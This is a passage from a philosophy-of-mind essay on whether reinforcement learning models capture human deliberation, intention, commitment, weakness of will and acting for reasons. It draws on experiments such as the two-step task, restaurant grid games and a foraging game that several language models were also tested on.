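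The informative rounds are those in which a reward follows a rare transition. A player might choose A, reach the blue screen (which follows A 30% of the time and B 70% of the time), pick a symbol there and win. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because choosing A ended in a win. A model-based learner raises its estimate of the blue screen's value, which favors B because B leads there more often. If the win adds 0.1 to the value of the blue screen, it adds 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 to the value of A and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 to the value of B, so the model-based learner becomes less likely to choose A.

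Players' choices reflected both model-free and model-based values. They tended to repeat a choice that had ended in a reward, but this tendency also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. Daw and colleagues fitted a model that mixes the two kinds of value, and the median weights were 61% for model-free values and 39% for model-based ones. Brain scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum, a region associated with dopamine and reward prediction errors, also reflected both kinds, although the researchers had expected it to follow model-free values alone. This signal was more model-based in players whose choices were more model-based. These results make it harder to picture a separate habit system that doesn't use the planner's model.

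The mixture may partly reflect how much players gained by planning. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original game gave players no real incentive to plan. *When models matter* (2026) reports that people planned more in a later test if the starting state had changed more often in earlier rounds. The results fit the idea that people learn when planning is worth the effort.

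Other researchers doubt that the model-free share is really model-free. Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine propose that people plan, but sometimes choose a whole sequence of actions in advance. A player who settles on "A, then the left-hand symbol" and wins will tend to repeat the sequence, whichever screen came up in between, and so will look like a model-free learner. In *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, Morris and Cushman (2019) replaced the game's win or no win with scores from −5 to 5, so that the two explanations predicted different choices. They found signs of both planned sequences and model-free learning.

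A more basic worry is that players may have misunderstood the game. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, kept the odds the same but replaced the abstract instructions with stories about magic carpets or spaceships that explained the rare transitions. The median weight on model-based values was 0.76 with the carpets and 0.79 with the spaceships, compared with 0.39 in the 2011 data.

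Feher da Silva and Hare also simulated players who only planned, but with a mistaken model of the game. One type assumed that choosing a particular first symbol halved the value of whatever came next. Another learned much more from common transitions than from rare ones. The standard analysis classed both as part planner and part model-free learner. In their full reanalysis, *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), they add that many real participants misunderstood the task in important ways. They conclude that people form a wide variety of models, and that a simple division into model-free and model-based learning cannot explain their behavior.

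The simulations show that the usual signature of model-free learning is ambiguous, but it is less certain that good instructions remove it. In a preregistered replication, researchers gave 59 people the magic carpet story and again found signs of both model-free and model-based learning, even after excluding everyone who had failed a question about the rules. For a second group, the symbols stayed in the same positions on the screen, so each one always went with the same hand movement. These players were somewhat more inclined to repeat choices that had just been rewarded, which suggests that some of the effect comes from ordinary motor habit.

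### Habits without values

Even a habit need not involve stored values. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) looked for model-free learning in a simpler task that involves no planning ahead. She analysed seven datasets covering 594 people. In most of the datasets, participants had to learn by trial and error which of three keys went with each picture. A block could include as few as two pictures, which are easy to hold in mind, or as many as six.

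Collins focused on people's mistakes. Each picture has two wrong keys. If someone has pressed one of them three times and the other once, a learner that lowers the value of unrewarded actions should prefer the key pressed once. With few pictures, people did avoid the errors they had made most often. With six pictures, this tendency disappeared in four of the five datasets that included blocks of that size. Late in learning, people in two of the datasets were more likely to make the mistake they had made more often.

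No combination of working memory and standard reinforcement learning that she tried could reproduce this pattern. The best model combined working memory, which is fast and uses feedback but holds little and fades quickly, with a slow habit-like process. The slow process strengthens the link between a picture and a key every time the person presses that key for that picture, whether the answer is right or wrong. The same model was best in the seventh dataset, where the feedback was usually but not always correct.

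The habit-like process would never learn the task on its own, and it performed at chance in Collins's simulations of a choice between two options. But working memory leads people to the right answer often enough for them to form a habit of choosing it, and the habit then helps them choose correctly. Together, the two processes behave much like a reinforcement learner, which explains how researchers could have mistaken them for one.

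This result fits poorly with valuationism, because neither process is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Someone who uses "reinforcement learning" for any system that improves its behaviour through reward could still apply it to the combination, but the term would then describe only what the system achieves. Collins tested a narrow kind of learning, with a few pictures and immediate feedback, and her model may not extend to habits that people build over months. Her earlier review also found a strong link between dopamine and prediction errors. Still, model-free learning ought to be easiest to find in tasks like this one.

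### Networks and programs that fit human choices

If the standard algorithms describe human learning only roughly, more flexible models should predict people's choices better. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, tested this using more than 600,000 choices by 862 people. Participants chose repeatedly among four options whose payoffs, from 1 to 100 points, drifted over time. The best reinforcement learning model, which allowed for forgetting and a tendency to repeat choices, correctly predicted 60.6% of the choices of people it had not been fitted to, compared with 25% for guessing. A recurrent neural network, a program that carries a rich memory from one choice to the next, predicted 68.3%.

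To find out why, Eckstein and colleagues built hybrids of the two. The first kept the structure of the reinforcement learning model, with one running value per option, but let a neural network learn any rule for updating those values. It predicted 60.8%, which is no real improvement, and the rule it learned looked much like the textbook one. So the textbook rule is about as good as any rule of its kind. The model fails because it assumes that people reduce their past experience of each option to a single number. Eckstein and colleagues conclude that successful models need several flexible memories that track much more of the past.

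Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted small networks to the choices of individual animals and people in six reward-learning tasks, including the original two-step task, with data from 1,961 people. Networks with two to four units predicted human choices better than any standard model that tracked the same number of quantities, although networks with 5 to 20 units fitted people best. The networks have many more adjustable settings than the standard models, but this probably doesn't explain their advantage. The researchers scored them on choices they had not trained on, and when fitted to simulated reinforcement learners, the networks only matched the model that had generated the choices. Their advantage with real people therefore suggests that the standard models leave out something in human behaviour. The fitted networks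 suggest some candidates, such as learning rates that vary and a tendency to repeat choices that is stronger in some situations than in others.

A network of 20 units is still hard to interpret as a theory, so some researchers use language models to search for short computer programs that fit people's choices. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, a 2025 paper, points out that people can read the models it describes because they are written as code. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) found programs that performed about as well as specialised models in three tasks. Their system also rejects programs with an implausible structure and removes redundant settings. Without such constraints, the search tended to find programs that contradicted known regularities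 in behaviour and were less consistently related to other measures of people's thinking.

Reinforcement learning models predict people's choices far better than chance, but they miss patterns that other models capture. They also seem to misdescribe the process behind those choices, particularly the role of memory. Neither result directly shows whether that process is reasoning, because these tasks gave people little to reason about beyond which option would be rewarded.

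### Considerations that are not forecasts

Ana's friend releases her from her promise to help with the boxes and says she can take the shift if she wants. Suppose the friend would never have complained either way. The friend still needs just as much help, and every outcome Ana can foresee is as likely as before, but Ana now has one fewer reason to help.

The release cancels the promise rather than outweighing it. In a forward search, the agent represents everything as a probability or a reward and combines these by multiplying and adding. A modeller can account for the release by adding a reward for keeping promises that applies only while a promise is binding. But, as with the pang of guilt, something outside the calculation has to determine whether the promise still binds, and that is a large part of what Ana is thinking about.

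Inference raises a similar problem. Suppose the company does not let anyone work six days in a row, and Ana has worked the five days before Saturday. She can infer that she is not allowed to take the Saturday shift without having to imagine Saturday at all. We also judge her conclusion by a different standard from a forecast. If she misread the rule and concluded that she would not be working, and her employer then cancelled the shift for an unrelated reason, her prediction would be correct but her reasoning would still be bad.

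The example that seemed to favour forward search also depends on inference. The searching agent switched as soon as Ana's colleague told her about the cancellations. But before the search could begin, Ana had to get from "business is slow" to a probability of 0.5, which meant understanding the remark, deciding whether to trust her colleague and working out what it implied for Saturday. Inference also matters in the two-step task, where a story about magic carpets changed how people played. The standard model of the task describes how players use their model of the game, but explains much less about how they form one from a paragraph of instructions.

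Finally, deliberation can change the question a person is trying to answer. Ana starts by asking whether to accept the shift, but she might do better to ask whether the move could wait until Sunday, or whether a colleague would swap with her. The participants with the spider could see every path in the web before they began, and clicking could not add new ones. Ana's options aren't all laid out in advance, and noticing a new one may matter more than accurately evaluating the old ones. Noticing options takes more than choosing which distinctions to draw between situations, since a person can describe her situation well and still overlook something she could do.

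Simulation is still important. Much of what Ana needs to know is what will happen if she says yes, and people who are good at foreseeing consequences usually decide better. The objection is to the stronger claim that deliberating consists of simulating outcomes and adding up their rewards.

### Thoughts as actions

Defenders of the reinforcement learning view need not make that stronger claim. Sripada holds that learned value governs deliberation, the direction of attention and the control of what enters working memory, as well as bodily movements. On this view, recalling a promise, drawing an inference and asking a new question are all mental actions, which Ana performs because similar thoughts have proved worthwhile before. If she has often regretted forgetting a promise, checking for promises will have a high value by the time her manager calls.

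The metalevel framework can accommodate this without any change to its mathematics. Its list of mental steps could include "look for another option" or "check whether this follows" as well as "imagine the next outcome", each with its own required effort and expected benefit. The reply also explains how a person selects which conclusions to draw, which a theory of valid inference does not. Any set of premises has endless consequences, nearly all of them useless, and learned value is a plausible guide to the few worth drawing.

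But choosing to take a step in reasoning is different from taking it correctly. Ana may work out her pay for the shift because sums like this have proved useful. That explains why she multiplies 8 hours by £14, but not why she gets £112. Two people could have the same learned value for "check whether this follows", and one might reason well and the other badly. The difference would lie in how they carry out the mental action, which the theory has not yet explained.

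A defender could fill this gap by breaking the action into smaller ones and saying that learning shaped those too. A child who gets sums wrong is corrected, and keeps using the steps that lead to right answers. People may well acquire the ability this way, which would explain why they are reliable. This account will satisfy someone who thinks that good reasoning is just a reliable process, but not someone who thinks that a reasoner must also see why the conclusion follows. Their dispute depends on what it takes to act, or think, for a reason.

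The evidence for the reply is also incomplete so far. In the spider experiments, a click stood for only one kind of mental action, finding out what a step was worth, and the researchers set its cost. Extending the result to promises and inferences would require evidence that people choose what to think about next based on the learned value of those thoughts. Collins's findings are a reason not to assume this. In her task, people learned which key to press by remembering recent answers and repeating their earlier choices, and habits of thought might form in the same way. Ana may check for promises because checking has served her well, or only because she has always done it.

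## Choice, intention and commitment

At the end of her search, Ana has two numbers, 6.75 for accepting the shift and 6.3 for helping with the move. The simplest choice rule always takes the higher number, so she accepts. An agent that always followed this rule would never explore. Models of people therefore often use the softmax rule, which makes better options more likely without making them certain:

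P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

The sum covers every available action, and β (beta) controls how strongly the choice depends on value. Ana's probability of accepting is 0.5 when β is 0, about 0.75 when β is 2.5, and almost 0.99 when β is 10.

Both rules select only the current action and don't commit the agent to any later one. Suppose the two options are equally good and Ana's manager lets her change her answer until Saturday. If she chooses by softmax on Thursday evening, Friday morning, Friday evening and Saturday morning, the chance that she makes the same choice all four times is only one in eight. An agent that takes the highest-valued option is more consistent when one option is ahead, but only because the values stay the same. In the standard model, the agent chooses again at each step, and an earlier decision matters only if it has changed the state or the values, for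 instance by putting Ana's name on the rota, so a decision that she keeps to herself has no effect.

### What a decision settles

*Rational Planning Agency* (Bratman, 2017) holds that prior partial plans settle practical questions. If Ana privately decides on Thursday to help with a move on Saturday, the question of what to do on Saturday is closed. Her decision also raises new questions about means, such as how to get there and whether to bring gloves. And it filters her options, because she cannot rationally intend to do two things that she can see clash, even if she wants to do both. When somebody suggests a hike on Saturday, she therefore does not weigh it against the move.

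An intention also resists reconsideration, though not absolutely. Ana should think again if the friend postpones the move, but not because of light rain. Intending to do something also involves, roughly, expecting to do it. *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, credits this observation to the philosopher Gilbert Harman. A person can want to win the lottery without expecting to, but it would be strange to plan on winning.

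Bratman's account is meant for agents with limited time to think. Someone who could reconsider everything at every moment, instantly and without effort, would have much less use for settled plans. Ana can't do that, and her friend also needs to know whether to hire a bigger van. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, illustrate this need to know other people's plans with two possible dinner companions, one who promises to come and one who will decide on the night by comparing how much they want dinner with how much they hate the traffic.

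### Two restaurants

Cheng and colleagues tested whether people commit themselves even when nobody asks them to. In their first experiment, 50 students moved a hungry character across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two equally distant restaurants. The instructions asked them to take as few steps as possible and did not mention intentions. At each step there was a 10% chance that a "drift" would push the character off course.

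In the last of the ten rounds, the researchers controlled the drift. As soon as a player moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, the program pushed the character the opposite way, which left it closer to the other restaurant. The researchers ran the same round 50 times with a Markov decision process agent that chose by softmax, and it went to the closer restaurant every time. But 35 of the 50 people kept going to their original restaurant.

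In the next experiment, 20 people came to crossroads where one path led to a single restaurant and the other led to both. The two paths had the same expected reward, and the artificial agent showed no preference. People who reached the crossroads after four steps took the single-restaurant path about 86% of the time. In an online replication, they took it 64% of the time, but only 34% when the crossroads came at the start, so people who had not yet had time to decide preferred to keep their options open. Both preferences disappeared when the researchers moved the restaurants slightly so that each path led to both.

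A third game resembled Pac-Man. The screen always showed two dots, and whenever the player ate one, a new one appeared. Players favoured the dot that had been there longer, as if they had already planned to go there next. They chose the older dot 17% of the time when it was five steps farther away than the new one, but chose the new dot only 4% of the time when it was five steps farther away than the older one.

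These results count against a model in which only the restaurants and the number of steps matter, but they do not rule out every model that maximises reward. In the rigged round, the original restaurant was usually just two steps farther than the other, so a small penalty for changing course would make the artificial agent persist too. Such a penalty would be reasonable because planning a new route takes effort.

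Cheng and colleagues think effort is probably part of the explanation but doubt it is enough. Planning a route across an empty grid is easy. At the crossroads, working out which path keeps both restaurants within reach should take more effort than picking a path at random. And if people took the single-restaurant path to save effort, they should have preferred it at the start as well, but they avoided it.

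### An imagined observer

It is possible to build commitment into a reinforcement learning agent. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Intentional commitment through an internalized theory of mind*, designed one that begins by maximising the average of the two restaurants' rewards. A second process watches its moves, as an onlooker would, and estimates which restaurant it is heading for. Once the two probabilities differ by more than a threshold, the agent picks a restaurant at random in line with those probabilities and ignores the reward for the other. It also gets a bonus for moves that make its goal easy to recognise:

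bonus = P(s′ | s, chosen goal) / Σ P(s′ | s, goal)

The sum covers both goals. If the agent would take the open path half the time whichever restaurant it wanted, the bonus for that path is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. If it would take the other path half the time when heading for its chosen restaurant, and never when heading for the alternative, that path's bonus is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0) = 1. The agent therefore prefers the path that reveals its goal.

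After the researchers fitted the threshold and the bonus weight to people's choices at the crossroads, the agent's choices correlated with the human choices at 0.98. With the same settings, the agent also returned to its original restaurant in 90% of runs with a rigged drift. So a reward-maximising planner can be part of a committed agent, but the agent's commitment comes from an added rule, not found in the standard theory, that changes which rewards it pursues.

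The imagined onlooker reflects a hypothesis that people first developed commitment for cooperating with others and later came to use it alone. In *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues had people play the restaurant game alone, with a computer-controlled player on the screen, with another person on the screen, or with someone behind them reading a book. All three kinds of company made people stick more firmly to their original restaurant. When another player was on the screen, people also tended to avoid the restaurant that player seemed to want, although the instructions said this was unnecessary.

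The presence of others often makes people more alert, but this would not easily explain the result, since more alert players should have wasted fewer steps. The order in which children develop also fits the hypothesis. Children can keep joint commitments by the age of three, but an earlier study found that they begin to commit to their own future goals only at about six. Still, this evidence is indirect, because the presence of others can strengthen a behavior without being its origin, as when people lift heavier weights while being watched.

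### When persistence is costly

*Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (Holton, Grohn and colleagues, 2024) studied commitment in a game where it could do more harm. Players filled a net with crab, octopus or fish, and scored only when it was full. Each turn offered a different amount of each animal, and switching to another animal emptied the net. The offers changed gradually and sometimes abruptly, so abandoning a half-full net was often the better choice.

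Of the models the researchers tried, a forward search best described the choices of 30 players. It simulated future offers and picked the animal likely to fill the net soonest. But players stuck with their current animal for longer than the model did, especially when the net was nearly full. As the net filled, attractive offers of other animals lost their influence on players' choices faster than a fall in the supply of the current animal did. In a separate memory task, players were better at locating the symbol for the animal they were collecting than the symbols for other animals, and those with the largest advantage also persisted most in the main game.

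This looks like a weaker version of Bratman's filter, in which competing options receive less attention but are not excluded. It also hurt performance. In a group of 26 patients with brain lesions, damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) was associated with less persistence and better results. But the game displayed every offer on every turn, so avoiding reconsideration had little benefit. A tendency to stick to plans could lose points in this game and still help someone who has to look for her options and work out what each would involve.

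*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, March 2026) tested five language models from 2025 on a text version of this game. One of them, Centaur, was trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate people. Each model played 40 times, and the researchers compared the results with those of Holton's healthy participants. The indifference point in the table is how much better switching has to be before the player is as likely to switch as to persist. An ideal player would score 0.

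| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Chose the best alternative when switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.63 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 38.95 | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.67 | 94% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.08 | 90% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.07 | 82% |

The fifth model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, switched so rarely that the researchers could not calculate its indifference point. It changed animals once in each of ten games and never in the other 30. Centaur switched too readily. Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to people on all three measures, but Holton's data were public, so it may have seen them in training. Qwen3 32B was about as persistent as people but filled fewer nets, partly because it chose worse replacements.

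Persistence is also not enough for an intention. Molinaro and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-5.4, play a potion-brewing game through a website, as human participants would. It chose the same potion as on the previous turn 84% of the time, compared with 54% for people, and tended to repeat its ingredients whether or not they had worked. On Bratman's account, someone who intends to brew a potion keeps that end fixed and reasons about how to achieve it, so they would have tried a different recipe when the first one failed.

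### Explaining action without intentions

Valuationists can accept that people stick to their decisions, but they doubt that this requires a special state of intention. *Beyond Deliberation*, an anonymous abstract for a 2026 philosophy and psychology conference, describes Sripada's version of the view as one in which intentions explain little. On this version, if Ana turns up on Saturday, it is because helping has the higher value when she wakes up. Her decision on Thursday may have contributed, since she has told her friend and would be embarrassed to back out. She may also have learned that dithering tends to end badly.

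Sripada counts Peter Carruthers among the defenders of the reinforcement learning view, but Carruthers thinks intentions are needed as well. In *The Will*, he argues that cognitive science already relies on a notion of intention that does not reduce to other states. Intentions are "cold", meaning they have no feeling of their own, so it is puzzling that they can withstand temptation. He suggests that when people recall an intention, the value they place on being steadfast can make them want to carry it out. Thinking about an option that would frustrate the intention also tends to feel bad. An active intention also directs attention towards whatever serves it and suppresses competitors. For example, when a student tempted by a video game remembers that she meant to study, she starts wondering where she left her textbook, and the game becomes less distracting.

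His account fits the results from the fishing game, where attention and persistence were associated. It also shows that someone can think learned values move people to act and still need intentions to explain which values influence people at a given moment.

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, an anonymous abstract for the same conference, challenges Bratman more directly. It defines planning as simulating the outcomes of future decisions with a model of the environment. Ana cannot work out what helping is worth without some idea of how she would get there, because helping is worth less if the trains are not running. So she selects the end and the means together. On this view, an intention forms during planning at the earliest, and it does not switch her from thinking about ends to thinking about means.

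*Evaluative Cognition* gives another reason to evaluate whole plans: the value of a goal depends on how one achieves it. Eating ice cream may be an excellent goal, but a plan to eat it straight after a dill pickle is not a very good plan.

These arguments show that people often have to think about means before they settle on an end, and a planning theorist can agree. Ana may check that the trains are running, decide to help, and leave the choice of train until Saturday. Her decision is useful partly because she can make it before she has worked out the rest. The evidence in the abstract comes mostly from tasks with a few choices in quick succession, in which a player can simulate the whole plan at once and has little reason to settle part of it early. Simulation also does not break ties. In the restaurant game, both destinations had the same value, yet people picked one and stuck to it.

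### Options as plans

Reinforcement learning can treat several steps as one choice. In 1999 Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced "options", which are courses of action that an agent can select as a unit. An option specifies the states in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and the probability of stopping in each state. For example, the option "go to the friend's flat" could start at home, cover the walk and the train, and stop at the door.

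If an option takes k steps and ends in state s′, its value is the expected total of the rewards along the way and the best value available at the end:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′)

Here o′ is whichever option comes next. Suppose the journey takes three steps, each with a reward of −1 for the effort, and arriving is worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the option is worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58. Ana can compare this figure with the value of going to work, and she doesn't have to consider every turn on the way. The same method can group arm movements into the option "pick up the box", so the agent can simulate the day in large or small steps.

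An agent that runs an option to its end is committed in a limited sense, since it does not choose again at every step. But Sutton and colleagues proved that, if the agent's values are correct, it never does worse by interrupting an option whenever another looks better. An agent that could check its values without effort would therefore gain no reward from persistence itself. This agrees with Bratman's view that plans matter because agents are limited.

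Options also differ from plans in that an option needs a policy for every state it might pass through, whereas Ana's plan for Saturday still has gaps. Nor does an ordinary option have to be consistent with the agent's other plans. If Ana intends to help until six and to meet her sister across town at five, she has to revise one of those intentions, even before either appointment begins. A modeller could capture this requirement only by storing future commitments in the state and adding a rule against conflicts between them, and the result would look a lot like Bratman's theory.

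### Intentions in memory

*Beyond Deliberation* proposes a combination of this kind. It argues that valuationists should let intentions filter options, so that an option that conflicts with a standing commitment tends to drop out before the person works out its value. A filter based on value alone could not do this, because the person might value the excluded option highly.

The proposal also changes planning theory, which describes people as revising their intentions by deliberating. The abstract's example is a woman who decides on a career and finds, months later, that the plan no longer moves her, though she has received no decisive news and never sat down to reconsider. This can happen because an intention has to stay in memory until the time to act, and memories change. Replaying past experiences can alter how valuable the plan seems, the feelings attached to it can shift, and its details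 can fade until only the gist is left. The proposal adds a monitoring process that starts deliberation only when such changes are large enough to make deliberating worthwhile.

Losing detail can also change what the filter excludes. If the woman's commitment to a particular job fades into a commitment to a type of career, the filter no longer excludes a similar job elsewhere. By Saturday, Ana's intention to carry boxes at ten might have become an intention to support her friend. Taking the shift and bringing dinner round afterwards would then seem compatible with her intention, though her friend might not consider that support.

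This account of how people drift away from their plans is plausible, but it is only a proposal. The fishing game supports it in part, since attractive alternatives lost influence as players progressed. A better test would give people a commitment and measure whether they overlooked valuable options that conflicted with it when a screen did not display every option each time. The account also does not settle whether such drift is ever rational. The fading of a memory is not a good reason for the woman to change careers, though she may have other reasons that are good.

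### Weakness of will

Suppose Ana judges that she ought to help her friend and, while she still thinks so, texts her manager to accept the shift instead. Davidson explained in 1970 why such cases are puzzling. If people most want to do what they judge best, and freely do what they most want, they would never freely act against their judgement. But they often seem to. Messerli, Fink and Reuter (2022) note in *The varying rationality of weakness of the will* that philosophers disagree about whether acting this way is even irrational.

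Haas thinks the puzzle of weakness of will comes from the everyday notion of desire. In the Brains Blog roundtable *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, she proposes replacing that notion with reward and value. Her 2018 paper, *An empirical solution to the puzzle of weakness of will*, draws on neuroscientific accounts of decision-making to develop a theory in which weakness of will is no longer puzzling. On her view, the mind contains several systems that value actions in different ways, and what a person does depends on the outcome of their competition.

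Suppose one system searches forward and gives helping a value of 7 and accepting a value of 6. Another relies on stored values, which after years of paydays are 9 for accepting and 3 for helping. If the mind averages the two systems' values, accepting gets 7.5 and helping gets 5. Ana accepts, even though the forward-searching system gave helping the higher value.

Haas's idea explains how people can be torn, and why careful thought does not always determine what they do. It requires separate systems that can conflict. Results from the two-step task and Collins's key-pressing experiments cast doubt on the usual division into model-free and model-based systems, but the general idea could still hold with a different division.

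It is harder to show that a conflict between systems amounts to acting against one's judgement. The well-trained rats that kept pressing a lever for food that had made them ill may have had a conflict of this kind, but few people would say the rats judged that they ought to stop. Ana could also act against her judgement without such a conflict. Both systems might favour the shift, because the pay is good and her friend will forgive her, while she still thinks she ought to keep her promise. Haas could reply that this judgement is a further valuation, which lost to the others. She would then have to explain what makes that valuation Ana's judgement about what to do, and not just another competing value.

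A model-based agent can at least take precautions against lapses it expects. If Ana predicts that she will give in when her manager calls again, switching off her phone may have the highest value now. Carruthers points out that much of what people call willpower works like this. People resist temptation by changing the situation, shifting their attention or thinking about the temptation differently.

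The philosopher Richard Holton instead treats weakness of will as a failure of intention. Suppose Ana resolves on Thursday to help, knowing that her manager will probably offer her more money. On Friday he offers an extra £10, and she talks herself into thinking that the shift is the better choice after all. When she accepts, she is not acting against her judgement, because it has changed. Holton would still call her weak-willed, because she too readily gave up a resolution she had made to withstand such offers. An agent that chooses afresh at every step cannot fail in this way, because it has no resolution to give up. If the extra £10 makes accepting the more valuable action, the agent ought to accept.

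## What it takes to act for a reason

Suppose Ana keeps her resolution, turns her manager down, and carries boxes on Saturday. Most people would say that she declined the shift for a reason. Nobody would say this of a vending machine that rejects a foreign coin, although it also responds sensibly to its input. Philosophers disagree about what Ana has that the machine lacks, and on some accounts a reinforcement learning agent has it too.

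### Causes and the question "Why?"

Ana's promise and her wish to borrow the van would each justify helping, so the fact that helping is justified does not determine which of them she acts on. Davidson argued that she acts on the reason whose belief and desire caused her to help. This account suits the reinforcement learning view because an agent that has learned what its actions lead to, and how rewarding the results are, already has something like beliefs and desires, and these cause its actions.

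But causation alone is not enough, as Davidson recognised. He imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. His belief and desire cause exactly the movement they would justify, but he does not drop the man intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out what it is for a belief and a desire to cause an action "in the right way".

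Someone who thinks people are reinforcement learners could suggest that a belief and desire cause an action in the right way when they do so through a comparison of values. The climber let go before he had chosen anything, so his belief and desire bypassed that comparison. Peter Railton has made a similar proposal, in which the affective system, the part of the brain that deals with emotion and reward, guides action by evaluating the options. Hochstetter and Wong (2017), in *Affective Control of Action*, reply that a solution would also have to include the motor system, because the causal chain can go wrong between the choice and the movement. They add that emotions affect behaviour in many ways that need not involve evaluation, such as stiffening a frightened person's muscles. Identifying a system that influences behaviour is therefore not enough to explain what it is for a person to control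 their behaviour.

Anscombe held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. She did not look for a special kind of cause. If somebody asks Ana why she is lifting a box, she can say that she is loading the van, and if they ask why she is doing that, she can say that she is helping her friend move. Each answer places what she is doing within a larger action. If she answers "No particular reason", the question still applies. But if somebody asks why she is standing on the cat's tail and she says she didn't know she was, she has rejected the question, and she was not standing on it intentionally.

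Ana also knows what she is doing without observing it, whereas her sister has to look to find out that Ana is loading a van. To show how an intention differs from a record of the facts, Anscombe describes a man who shops from a list and a detective who writes down what the man buys. If the detective's list differs from what the man buys, the list is wrong, but if the man's own list differs, the mistake is in what he bought.

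A reinforcement learning agent has some of this structure. The options that Sutton and colleagues proposed can nest inside one another, much as Ana's answers do. An agent that steers towards a goal state also changes its behaviour to fit the goal, as the shopper fits his purchases to his list. Its predictions are more like the detective's record, since the learning rule corrects them when they don't match events. But nothing in the standard algorithm corresponds to knowing that one is helping a friend, rather than just registering which action one has selected. Anscombe's followers would not expect another cause to supply that knowledge. Hochstetter and Wong note that these followers would probably reject the problem of deviant chains.

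### Learning what outputs are for

The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain in more basic terms how thought can govern behaviour. Butlin sets out his three conditions:

1. Some internal state of the system correlates with a feature of its surroundings.
2. The system learns to produce a certain output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state correlates with the feature.

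A bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at some of the pellets, finds that they taste good, and learns to peck whenever it is in that state. It learns this only because the state occurs when pellets are present. Dretske concludes that the state now represents red pellets, and that what it represents helps explain why the bird pecks.

The conditions exclude thermostats and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Both have internal states that track their surroundings and trigger a response, but neither learned to respond. Daniel Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning should matter, since evolution or a designer could have set up the same connections. Butlin thinks there is more to say about this but grants Dretske's claim that learning matters.

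His own objection is that the conditions are too easy to meet. When the image classifier AlexNet learns to label pandas, a pattern of activity comes to produce the label "panda" because it correlates with pictures of pandas. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions. It has a function, as a heart does, but it does not seem to be pursuing a goal.

Butlin adds the condition that the system must learn to produce outputs for their instrumental value, as DQN does when it makes moves that lead to points later. A robot programmed to take the shortest way through one particular maze does not qualify, because it never learned its moves, even though they are useful.

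This rules out some systems that people normally class as reinforcement learning. In a "bandit" problem, a learner chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, and its choices don't affect the situation it faces next. Butlin holds that systems for solving such problems are not generally agents, however fast they learn, because they have no later situations to steer towards. Eckstein and colleagues used a bandit problem, and the pictures in Collins's key-pressing task also appeared regardless of what people pressed. By Butlin's test, a program that learned only what these tasks require would not be an agent, though the people who did them obviously were. The studies therefore provide little evidence about the feature that he thinks makes reinforcement learners agents.

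The amendment also makes agency depend on a system's history. Suppose engineers record everything DQN does and use supervised learning to train a second network to copy it. Both networks make the same moves, but in Butlin's view only DQN acts. DQN makes its moves because similar moves led to points, while the copy makes them because they match the recording. He similarly excludes language models that have only learned to predict the next word, because their outputs during training do not affect what they see next. He wrote this in 2022, and it does not cover the many models that developers now train further by reinforcement learning on tasks with several steps.

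Butlin accepts that an exact replica of Ana that came into existence by chance would not be an agent at first either. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, say instead that if a person's abilities depend on how she is physically built, a perfect copy would share them. They still think that practice separates abilities from properties such as fragility. A vase is fragile because of its glass, whereas people and reinforcement learners have to develop their abilities by trying things and responding to feedback. Human abilities also fade without practice, but a network frozen after training keeps its abilities. Butlin still counts such a network as an agent because of how it came to behave as it does.

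A learning history might also determine which reason someone acts on. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill (2001) describes Ashwin, who buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. Sarah likes lilies, and she also appreciates flowers of any kind. Philosophers Butterfill calls Mentalists hold that Ashwin's reason depends on his state of mind, for instance on whether he acts on the belief that Sarah likes lilies or the belief that she appreciates any flowers. Those he calls Teleologists hold that it depends on what has to be true for his action to work in the normal way. On their view, if such gifts have worked in the past because the recipients liked lilies, Sarah's liking lilies is his reason.

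Reinforcement learning fits the Teleologists' account well, but the account gives an odd result for Ana. Suppose that keeping promises has paid off for her mainly because her friends returned the favour. On this account, her reason for helping is the prospect of a favour, even if she is thinking only of her promise and would help a friend who was about to emigrate and so was unlikely to return it. Her history may explain how she came to keep promises, but the account seems to misidentify her reason for helping now.

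### Acting on a model of the world

Butlin's amended conditions are for minimal agency, which a system could have without acting for reasons. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, goes further and argues that agents that search forward with a model of their environment have a form of agency that "may reasonably be called action for reasons". As Dung reports the argument in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, such agents represent what their actions lead to and how good the results are, so they act on "facts which count in favour of their actions, given their goals".

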